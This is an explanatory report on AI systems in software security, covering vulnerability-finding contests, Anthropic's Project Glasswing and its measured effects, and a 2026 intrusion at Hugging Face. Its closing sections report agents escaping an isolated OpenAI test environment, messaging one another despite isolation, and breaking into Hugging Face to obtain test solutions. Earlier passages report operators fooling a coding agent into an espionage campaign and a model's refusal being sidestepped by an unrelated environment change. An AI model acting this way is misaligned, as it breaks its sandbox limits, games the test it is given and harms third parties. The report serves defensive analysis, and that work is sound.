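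Each machine had to find flaws in compiled programs, write exploits to prove them and replace its own copies with patched versions. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system with only seven basic functions. The machines relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the later contest. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would make the program reach a particular line of code.

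For each program in each round, the score was:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

The blogger fuzyll found this scoring formula in a brochure, after DARPA's broadcast showed two contradictory versions. According to Computerworld, a machine earned points for three factors: security, by protecting its own programs; availability, by keeping them running well; and evaluation, by finding flaws in its opponents' programs.

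Because the factors multiply, a patch could lower the score even if it improved security. Suppose a patch doubles the security factor but slows the program so much that availability falls from 1 to 0.4. The score is then 20 percent lower than if the machine had left the flaw unpatched. A patch that reduces availability to zero reduces the score for that program to zero.

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported that Mayhem led for most of the tournament even though it crashed more than halfway through. Points accumulated from round to round, so the crash did not erase its lead. Outside a contest, an intruder could have attacked in the hours after the crash.

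Computerworld points out that the machines applied preset policies and did not learn during the contest. Mayhem's methods were therefore fixed, but the programs it defended changed whenever it patched them.

Mayhem then became the first machine invited to play against people in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference held the same week (DARPA, 2016). The organizers adopted the machine contest's format so that Mayhem could take part. Mayhem finished last, but LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the tournament, says the machine pulled ahead of human teams many times. A specialist with fixed methods could therefore keep up with expert hackers for a while in a simplified environment.

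### Flaws planted in real code

The AI Cyber Challenge used open-source software that people depend on, such as curl, which transfers data, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final using the teams' code and the organizers' database. They include organizers and members of the winning team, so they know the systems well but also have an interest in how the contest looks.

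In the final, the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the code, most of them newly written so that no model could have been trained on them. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a patch. It could also earn points by judging whether another tool's warning was correct and by linking findings about the same flaw. Later submissions earned fewer points, and a system that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of its total. Without this penalty, Theori, a security company, would have finished second.

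The systems combined language models with fuzzing and program analysis. Fuzzing alone often fails when a program first checks its input, for example by rejecting anything that isn't a valid compressed file. A language model can read the code, work out which format it expects and write a short script that produces suitable inputs, which a fuzzer then varies. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzing alone on the same flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs must satisfy more rules. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of those were in tasks where the system could see a recent change to the code, so the language models helped most where the search was already narrow.

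The following results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Code repositories searched | 5 | 28 |

Early reports, such as CyberScoop's, give 77 and 61 percent for the final because DARPA had at first counted 70 planted flaws.

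Better systems account for only part of the improvement. In the semifinal, a system had to trigger a flaw itself for its patch to count, while in the final the organizers tested patches against inputs from every team. The finalists also had larger budgets and better language models. The percentages combine the work of all seven systems, and no single system found 86 percent.

Even together, the systems remained in the range where Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favors the attacker. If an attacker also found 86 percent of the flaws, independently of the defenders, it would find about eight that the defenders had missed. Including flaws that the defenders found but did not patch, it would have about 17 available. The real numbers would probably be lower, because a flaw that is hard for one side to find is usually hard for the other.

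The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, while Microsoft took twelve days after disclosure to patch the Microsoft Defender flaw of April 2026. The two figures are not fully comparable, since Microsoft also had to test its patch and distribute it to customers.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but it counts any correct submission as a success, including a judgment on another tool's warning. Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched. This overestimates the cost for one defender, because the total covers seven teams doing the same work.

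Counts of the real flaws differ. DARPA lists 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The systems patched none of the C flaws and 11 of the Java flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues after the contest, but that some were not security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so they don't consider an input that merely causes an error to be a flaw. A system that doesn't take this rule into account will still report such inputs.

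### Patches that only look right

A machine can check that a patched program still builds, that the known attack no longer works and that the program passes its tests. These checks are the specification for the patch, but a patch can pass them all and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI patchers, one of them Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 38 percent of Claude Code's to be wrong, and 46 percent of the other patcher's. Even the more accurate contest systems typically had error rates of 16 to 21 percent.

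Some of the wrong patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, which left the cause in place. Others protected only the path the known attack had used. In one respect such a patch is worse than none, because the defender records the flaw as closed and stops looking for it. A companion post by Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation describes a partial remedy, having several systems write patches and selecting the one most likely to be correct. This did at least as well as the best single system, but a person still had to catch the remaining errors.

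Systems sometimes fixed more instances of an error than they had found. A program called shadowsocks had the same error at five places in one long function, and three systems patched places where they had not triggered it. A person or a language model can recognize a repeated coding error and correct every instance, whereas the repairs to KataGo did not generalize to new versions of the ring attack.

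### Defenders that failed without an attacker

Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won the final with 392.8 points, nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori did well early on and then stopped scoring, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing. Another team's system ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its work and never recovered. Team Atlanta's system also failed silently on every task from one Java project. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only ordinary techniques would have finished in the top three.

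These failures were accidental, but an attacker could cause one deliberately. An attacker who knew that a defender stops working when its disk fills up could submit a very large project, then attack the software the defender was no longer checking. The terabyte of Wireshark files had roughly the same effect as a deliberate attack on the defending system.

### Use since the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and offered them another $1.4 million for using the systems on important software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts two of the resulting tools. One, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Woeste reports that maintainers have confirmed 43 of these flaws and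 patched 36.

Operators of hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure have been slower to adopt the contest systems. A researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators think their own staff are sufficient, and others can't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, working with the US Department of Health and Human Services. According to Georgia Tech, the systems were also hard to reuse because they depended on infrastructure that few others have, and nobody had committed to maintaining the systems. Its researchers built OSS-CRS, the other tool that the foundation hosts, to run them on ordinary computers.

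Open release helps attackers too, since they can run the same systems on software whose maintainers haven't.

### What the rules left out

Neither contest included employees to deceive or passwords to steal. The machines in the 2016 contest faced real opponents, who could attack only by submitting exploits for the programs in the game. They could not break into a rival's computer or tamper with the scoring. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the flaws were already in the code when the search began, and nobody changed them in response to the defenders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let systems attack one another's patches.

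The later contest also defined a flaw narrowly. Proof of a flaw had to be an input that made a program behave abnormally, and the organizers supplied the small test programs, called harnesses, that fed inputs to the code. They excluded five tasks from scoring because those had no harness. A help desk that resets passwords without verifying the caller's identity would not have counted as a flaw. No one tested whether an attacker could mislead the language models by planting instructions in the code they read, as in the prompt injections that defeated other AI agents.

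Real intruders use the routes that the contests excluded. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, the operators persuaded the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organizations, including collecting passwords and moving from one machine to the next. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The weaknesses were familiar, such as unpatched software and default passwords, and automated patching would help only with the unpatched software.

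### One model on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* describes 23 matches in October 2025 in which attackers and defenders worked at the same time. Two teams each had one attacking agent and one defending agent. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from Anthropic, so differences in skill could not explain the result. Both teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes. Each defending agent had the administrator's password for its own machine, while each attacking agent had only the address of the other team's machine.

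| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw significantly more often than attackers got in. But patching one flaw does not secure a machine that has several, and many defenders damaged their own services. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Successful attacks decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. In the other eight, the winning team had kept its services running better. Mayhem's designers had faced the same problem in 2016, when the scoring formula penalized patches that disrupted a program.

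Under the two stricter definitions of defense, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but it could still be large. For the strictest one, *Cybersecurity AI* gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 30 in the attackers'. The attack and defense rates also measure different things. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, and a company that cares only about keeping intruders out would count all 33 as successes. Only seven of those defenses met the strictest definition, because the rest had patched nothing or interrupted a service.

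The short time limit probably hurt the attackers more than the defenders, since an intrusion usually takes several steps. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully automatic. The instructions prohibited attacks that would destroy or overload a system, and all the matches ran on a commercial training platform.

### Networks with nobody on guard

Britain's AI Security Institute tests attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. One range simulates a company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models,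 with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten.

These success rates are much higher than in the October matches, but the models are newer and the attackers had an easier task. At first the institute's ranges had no active defenders, so nobody closed a stolen account or disconnected a compromised machine. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the better of the two AI defenders slowed the attacker considerably on a network of this kind.

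Detection matters more as an attack gets longer. If each of 32 steps had an independent 5 percent chance of alerting someone, only about 19 percent of complete attacks would go unnoticed. The real chance per step may be higher for now, because according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. On a range without defenders, nothing penalizes a model for being noisy, and developers who trained one to avoid detection might get a much stealthier attacker. A full attempt at the simulated attack that the centre described cost about £65, so an attacker could afford to practice.

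## Project Glasswing: defenders searching their own code

The finalists in DARPA's second contest searched mostly for flaws that the organizers had planted. In April 2026, some of the world's largest software companies began searching their own products with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided the model was too good at breaking into software to release publicly, so it gave selected defenders access first, to let them fix what flaws they could before attackers had anything comparable. This is a small version of the head start that Drexler's plan requires, except that nobody knows how long it will last.

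### Who received the model

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself. The others are Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

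One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Coral, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, uses OpenBSD as her example of code kept small enough for careful review. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which encodes and decodes video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without supplying the input that makes it fail.

### Fifty narrow searchers

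Mythos Preview will attempt almost any task that someone gives it in words, so it is not a bounded service by itself. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, turns it into one by determining what the model reads, which tools it can run and when a task ends.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for millions of internet applications, ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) first explains that giving a general coding agent a whole repository and asking it to find vulnerabilities had failed the year before. Such an agent pursues one idea at a time and usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before its working memory fills up. Cloudflare replaced this approach with an eight-stage pipeline.

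| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recon | An agent reads the repository, describes where outside input enters and which parts trust each other, and writes the first list of tasks |
| Hunt | About fifty agents work at once, each looking for one class of attack in one part of the code |
| Validate | A separate agent rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding |
| Gapfill | Areas that the hunters covered only lightly go back on the list |
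| Dedupe | Findings with the same cause become one record |
| Trace | For a flaw in shared code, agents check whether an attacker's input can reach it through each program that uses the code |
| Feedback | Each reachable flaw becomes a new task in the affected programs |
| Report | An agent writes up the result in a fixed format |

Suppose a function builds a command from the name of an uploaded picture. One hunter gets only that function, a note that strangers choose the names, and the instruction to look for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a command. The hunter hides a command in a file name and runs the code in a scratch directory to see whether the command runs. The checker then tries to disprove the finding, perhaps by arguing that an earlier step removes the dangerous characters. If it can't, the tracer looks for programs that pass such names in from the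 internet.

Each agent therefore has a narrow task and limited authority. The checker can't file its own findings, so it can't add guesses to the list it is meant to shorten. Cloudflare found that setting two agents against each other worked much better than telling one agent to be careful. It advises giving the second agent a different prompt and a different model, which should also make the two less likely to share a blind spot. Cloudflare doesn't publish how many false findings the checker removed, so the evidence for this design is its engineering team's judgment.

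The agents' tasks were narrow but drew on broad ability. Other leading models in the same harness found a fair number of the same flaws. They usually stopped there, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack and prove that it worked.

The harness limits the agents but not the person who runs it, so anyone with the model and a similar harness could search somebody else's code. Anthropic gave its partners a version of the model without the extra safeguards of its public models. This version still refused some requests, but inconsistently. It once declined to study a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals can't serve as a complete safety boundary.

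The pipeline also has gaps. No hunter is assigned to a class of attack that never makes it onto the task list. Gapfill helps with areas that agents neglected and counteracts the model's tendency to return to attacks that have already worked, but it can't add a kind of attack that neither the agents nor the engineers have thought of. In another post, Cloudflare warns that an agent confined to one repository can't see how other applications use that code, and that the interfaces between components contain more bugs than people might expect. The trace stage is meant to search these connections.

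### What changed at the firms with access

Companies' own accounts can't show what would have happened without the model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) addresses that question with public records of disclosed flaws. It compares 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. None of the Chinese firms could join, because Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

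His method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If disclosures tripled at the firms with access and grew by half at the others, the method would credit access with a doubling. The equation is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all of them. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures at the firms with access rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. As a check, he repeated the calculation with an invented launch date a year earlier and found no effect.

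He used a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China. That comparison ends in May 2026 because some of these firms may have gained access in June.

| Change at the firms with access | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not significant |
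| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |

The large gap in the first row is partly due to timing. The second comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, when the effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller. But the Chinese firms are a less natural match. Even the 27 best known averaged only about five disclosed flaws a month each before the launch, compared with 29 at a firm with access, and Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its rules around the time of the launch. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also excludes, provides almost no information, because the nine in the sample had only ten recorded flaws in total. The evidence for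 an increase is good, but the evidence that access caused disclosures to more than double is weaker.

The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, increased about as much as those that a crash or a crafted input can confirm.

The most direct sign that the model was responsible is that finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. But these account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled, and most of that growth came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have been newcomers using public AI tools on well-known products, so part of the rise may have another cause.

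Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn rewards by reporting flaws to software makers. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than researchers without that background, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. He concludes that they moved to code the model had not reached, which would spread some of the benefit to firms without access. However, the 57 percent is a relative figure, and the Glasswing firms' monthly count of flaws credited to researchers from 2024 roughly doubled. Mosk also notes that part of the relative decline may continue a drift that began in 2025.

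### Fewer attacks, or more flaws to divide them by

The fall in the share of flaws exploited could come entirely from firms disclosing more flaws, without the drop in attacks that defenders hope for. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7 percent, within three months. If the firms disclose twice as many flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.9 percent.

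Neither the number of exploited flaws nor the number of zero-days changed relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk therefore calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Exploitation is so rare that his data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

His results do count against the fear that hundreds of extra disclosures a month would show attackers where to look and lead to a wave of attacks. No such wave appeared, even though the new flaws scored as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scale and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Attackers may have lacked the capacity to use the extra flaws, and AI could give them that capacity.

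A fall in the number of zero-days would be better evidence for the defender's side, because it would mean that defenders had found flaws that attackers were about to use. It is too early to expect one, because the 13 firms have only about four zero-days a month and, before the program began, attackers had largely developed the ones they used by September.

### One flaw in curl, thousands of reports elsewhere

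Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, did not see a leap in ability. Stenberg's (2026) blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* stresses that the model found only one. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* describes the flaw as low in severity and adds that the other reported issues were either already known or unrelated to security. In a passage reposted on Bubbles, Stenberg concludes that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

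OffSeq also reports the opposite interpretation, that curl was already unusually secure. Earlier AI tools had found more problems in curl than Mythos Preview did, which could mean that they were just as good or that they had left little to find. If they had left little to find, curl would be near the end of the search in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where even a much better tool finds very few new flaws. In Firefox, a far larger program, its maker Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Because curl is a single well-maintained project, its result is weak evidence of how the model performs on other software.

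Even accurate reports take up a maintainer's time. OSS Scanner, a free service from Anthropic, later sent curl 45 findings, 41 of which identified real problems. Stenberg calls their severity "trivial" and says users had never run into them. Eleven were still open when he wrote, and he was wondering whether to stay in the program.

Most projects have fewer people to deal with such reports. By May 22, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these, mostly at outside security firms. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were both real and serious. Maintainers had received an estimated 530 reports of serious flaws and had patched 75. That week, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted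 the public dashboard's totals for flaws of every severity, which were 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 known patches.

These counts came early, when maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for preparing a fix, and Anthropic expected many more patches. But it also described maintainers as overloaded, partly by the many low-quality AI-generated reports they received from other people. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Its average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw probably understates the delay, because it excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

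Companies can fix their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organization to accept and publish each repair. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Anthropic usage credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. The credits should pay for more drafting and testing of patches, but maintainers still have to decide whether to trust the patches.

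Mosk's study found no sign of a bottleneck in fixing flaws that had become public, the only ones he could observe. He looked at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes on outside researchers' finds, had reported to software makers. Firms with access took no longer than before to fix them, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their users, were also as quick as before. But Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month. There may be delays among the flaws that are not yet public.

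Later totals are larger but no easier to interpret. Partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws by July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches released. Dividing patches by flaws would not give a patch rate. The data came from only 33 reports, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes, and organizations classified their findings differently and reported incomplete data.

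### From discovery to an installed patch

A flaw in wolfSSL shows where defenders can lose their lead. Billions of devices use this open-source cryptography library, for example to check that a website is genuine. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that this check relies on, which could have let an attacker put up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

Under Anthropic's procedure, people first reproduce a flaw and reassess its severity. They check whether a fix already exists, then write a detailed report for the maintainers, who design, test and release a patch. In wolfSSL's case, that work was complete by May 22. Until then, the defenders had the advantage as long as no attacker had found the flaw independently.

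Once the patch is released, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what the maintainers repaired, which takes far less skill than finding the flaw. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. The corrected library protects a device only after the manufacturer builds it into the device's software and the owner installs the update. Some devices will be in places where nobody thinks to update them. Anthropic's account and Mosk's data both end with the patch, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many devices have it.

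The lead over attackers is probably a matter of months. According to Mosk, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models perform on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. If the lead is about that long, a flaw discovered in early April and published after the usual 90 days leaves everyone one to four months to install the patch. A large cloud company may need only days. Smaller organizations, the subject of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, are often much slower. In the 100-flaw example, a patch missing in only 1 percent of cases was enough to undo a nearly complete search. Three security organizations, in a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, predict that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

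Cloudflare doubts that patching faster will solve this. It knows of more than one team that aims to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's disclosure. If the tests that catch unintended damage take a day, a team can meet that target only by skipping them. Cloudflare let the model write some patches, and a few fixed the flaw but broke something else that depended on the code.

Cloudflare recommends making an unpatched flaw less useful to an attacker. A filter in front of an application can block the input that triggers the flaw. If the parts of an application are isolated from one another, an intruder in one can't reach the rest. And a company that can update every copy of its software at once doesn't have to wait for each team to do it. Cloudflare sells products of this kind, so it has an interest in the advice, but the reasoning is the same as for Coral's hashed passwords, because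 the defense no longer depends on the code having no flaws left.

### Who gets to defend

Until recently, a defender's tools depended mostly on budget and skill, but with Project Glasswing they also came to depend on whether a supplier granted access. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was vetting applicants for its own models in a similar way. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries on June 2. Stenberg had signed a contract for access weeks before his test, but he never received it, and Anthropic eventually offered to involve someone else instead.

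On October 6 Anthropic merged the project into a wider program with three levels of access, which it describes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The lowest level is for defensive work such as analyzing malware, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The second also allows authorized attacks on an organization's systems but is not open to individuals. The third is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

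The levels also show how operators can set different limits on one general model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. At the second level, they blocked none and the model completed 34. As intended, the filters therefore limit defenders at the lowest level to much less than the model can do. The test doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone trying to get past them.

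Two days later Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company began offering regular free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

Unequal access can also endanger the companies that have access. Patches to open-source code protect anyone who installs them, including firms in China and Russia. But flaws in a Chinese company's own router software go unfixed unless the company finds them with weaker tools or an outside researcher reports them. Mosk notes that the exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers link into large networks of infected devices. An open-ended agent looking for computing power could take over these devices first, then use them to attack the companies that had been able to secure their own code.

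## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Project Glasswing's partners mostly look for flaws inside individual programs, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 combined weaknesses in systems that several organizations ran. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used models that OpenAI had built and was testing for hacking ability, and no person directed their steps. Hugging Face detected and removed the agents before anyone knew where they had come from.

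### Five days in July

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. Some agents escaped the environment, looked for material about the test and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the solutions.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) dates the first recorded action to 02:28 UTC on July 9, when the agents were setting up a base on an outside computer. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they reached Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, on Saturday, July 11. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of computers that share work). The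 last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13. By July 16, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it had removed the agents' foothold and rebuilt the affected machines.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, roughly 160 an hour, most of which accomplished nothing. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reviewed the agents' behavior without payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of AI models. They counted about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

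The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. But Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. They also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or software packages that people download.

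### Four protected parts and the trust between them

The route crossed a package service, outside accounts, a data-processing pipeline and cloud credentials.

| Part of the route | Its job | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Package service at OpenAI | Supply software packages to isolated test machines | Agents will use it only to get packages |
| Outside accounts | Let people publish and read datasets | Whoever holds an account's key is its owner |
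| Data-processing pipeline at Hugging Face | Read uploaded datasets and prepare them for users | A dataset can't make the pipeline do anything else |
| Cloud credentials | Let Hugging Face's machines use its other systems | A request with a valid credential comes from Hugging Face's own software |

The test machines had no direct internet connection, the accounts required secret keys, and the clusters required credentials. The agents still got through because each system accepted what the previous one passed on. This was a seam attack, meaning it used the trust between two systems, which neither system's own protection covers.

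Reviewing each weakness separately could miss the danger. A key left in public view may seem to endanger only its owner's datasets, and a flaw in the pipeline may seem minor if only account holders can reach it. But a stranger can use the key to reach the flawed pipeline. OpenAI's report similarly says that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that nobody notices when assessing each weakness alone. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, adds that companies give such pipelines almost no scrutiny because they regard them as plumbing.

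This matters for Drexler's proposal because dividing work among more services creates more boundaries between them. Ten services have at most 45 pairs to check, while a hundred have 4,950. Most pairs never exchange anything, and a designer can block exchanges between many of the rest. But an attacker can also use routes through three or four services, which far outnumber the pairs.

According to Hugging Face, a capable human could have found and exploited the same weaknesses. The agents differed from a human mainly in how many attempts they could make. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing a useful step. A person who makes 200 attempts over a weekend has about a 4 percent chance of finding one, while 17,600 attempts give a 97 percent chance. The 1 in 5,000 figure is invented, and the calculation treats attempts as independent, whereas the real agents could build on credentials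 and techniques that other agents had posted.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described one kind of seam attack in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example came from Tymshare, whose customers paid to use a shared computer. The computer had a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and the same directory held Tymshare's billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

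The compiler served both the company and the customer and had no way to indicate whose permission it was using for which file, so the customer did not need to steal a password or take control of the compiler. Hardy called it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. His remedy was a "capability", a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Customers could then give the compiler access only to files they were allowed to change themselves.

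Hugging Face's pipeline was also a confused deputy. A stranger who uploaded a dataset had no right to read the company's production credentials, but the pipeline processed the dataset on machines where those credentials were available. The agents prepared datasets that made the pipeline disclose the credentials. So was the messaging agent in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which had permission to send email and used it on an attacker's behalf.

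The pipeline's only job was to prepare datasets for users, but it had access to several clusters, which that job didn't require. Hugging Face lists overly broad access among the weaknesses, along with long-lived credentials. Narrower access would have made the first trick much less useful, though it would not have prevented it.

Hardy's remedy does not cover the whole incident, because once the agents had stolen a credential, they could use its authority directly and no longer needed a deputy. An intruder could steal a capability too. Credentials that expire after an hour help because an intruder has to keep stealing new ones, and each theft is another chance for someone to notice. They help less while the intruder controls a machine that receives new credentials automatically.

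### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to pick out security records that deserve attention. No single record revealed the intrusion, but the system flagged it by correlating several weak signals.

An invented example shows why correlation works. A company has 1,000 machines and watches for three oddities: a file that fails to load, a login from a new place and an unusual request to another system. Each day, each oddity has a 1 in 100 chance of happening on any one machine for innocent reasons. If every oddity raises an alarm, the staff get about 30 false alarms a day and soon stop reading them. If an alarm requires all three on the same machine on the same day, an intruder who causes all three still triggers it, but a false alarm occurs only about once in three years, assuming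 the oddities are independent.

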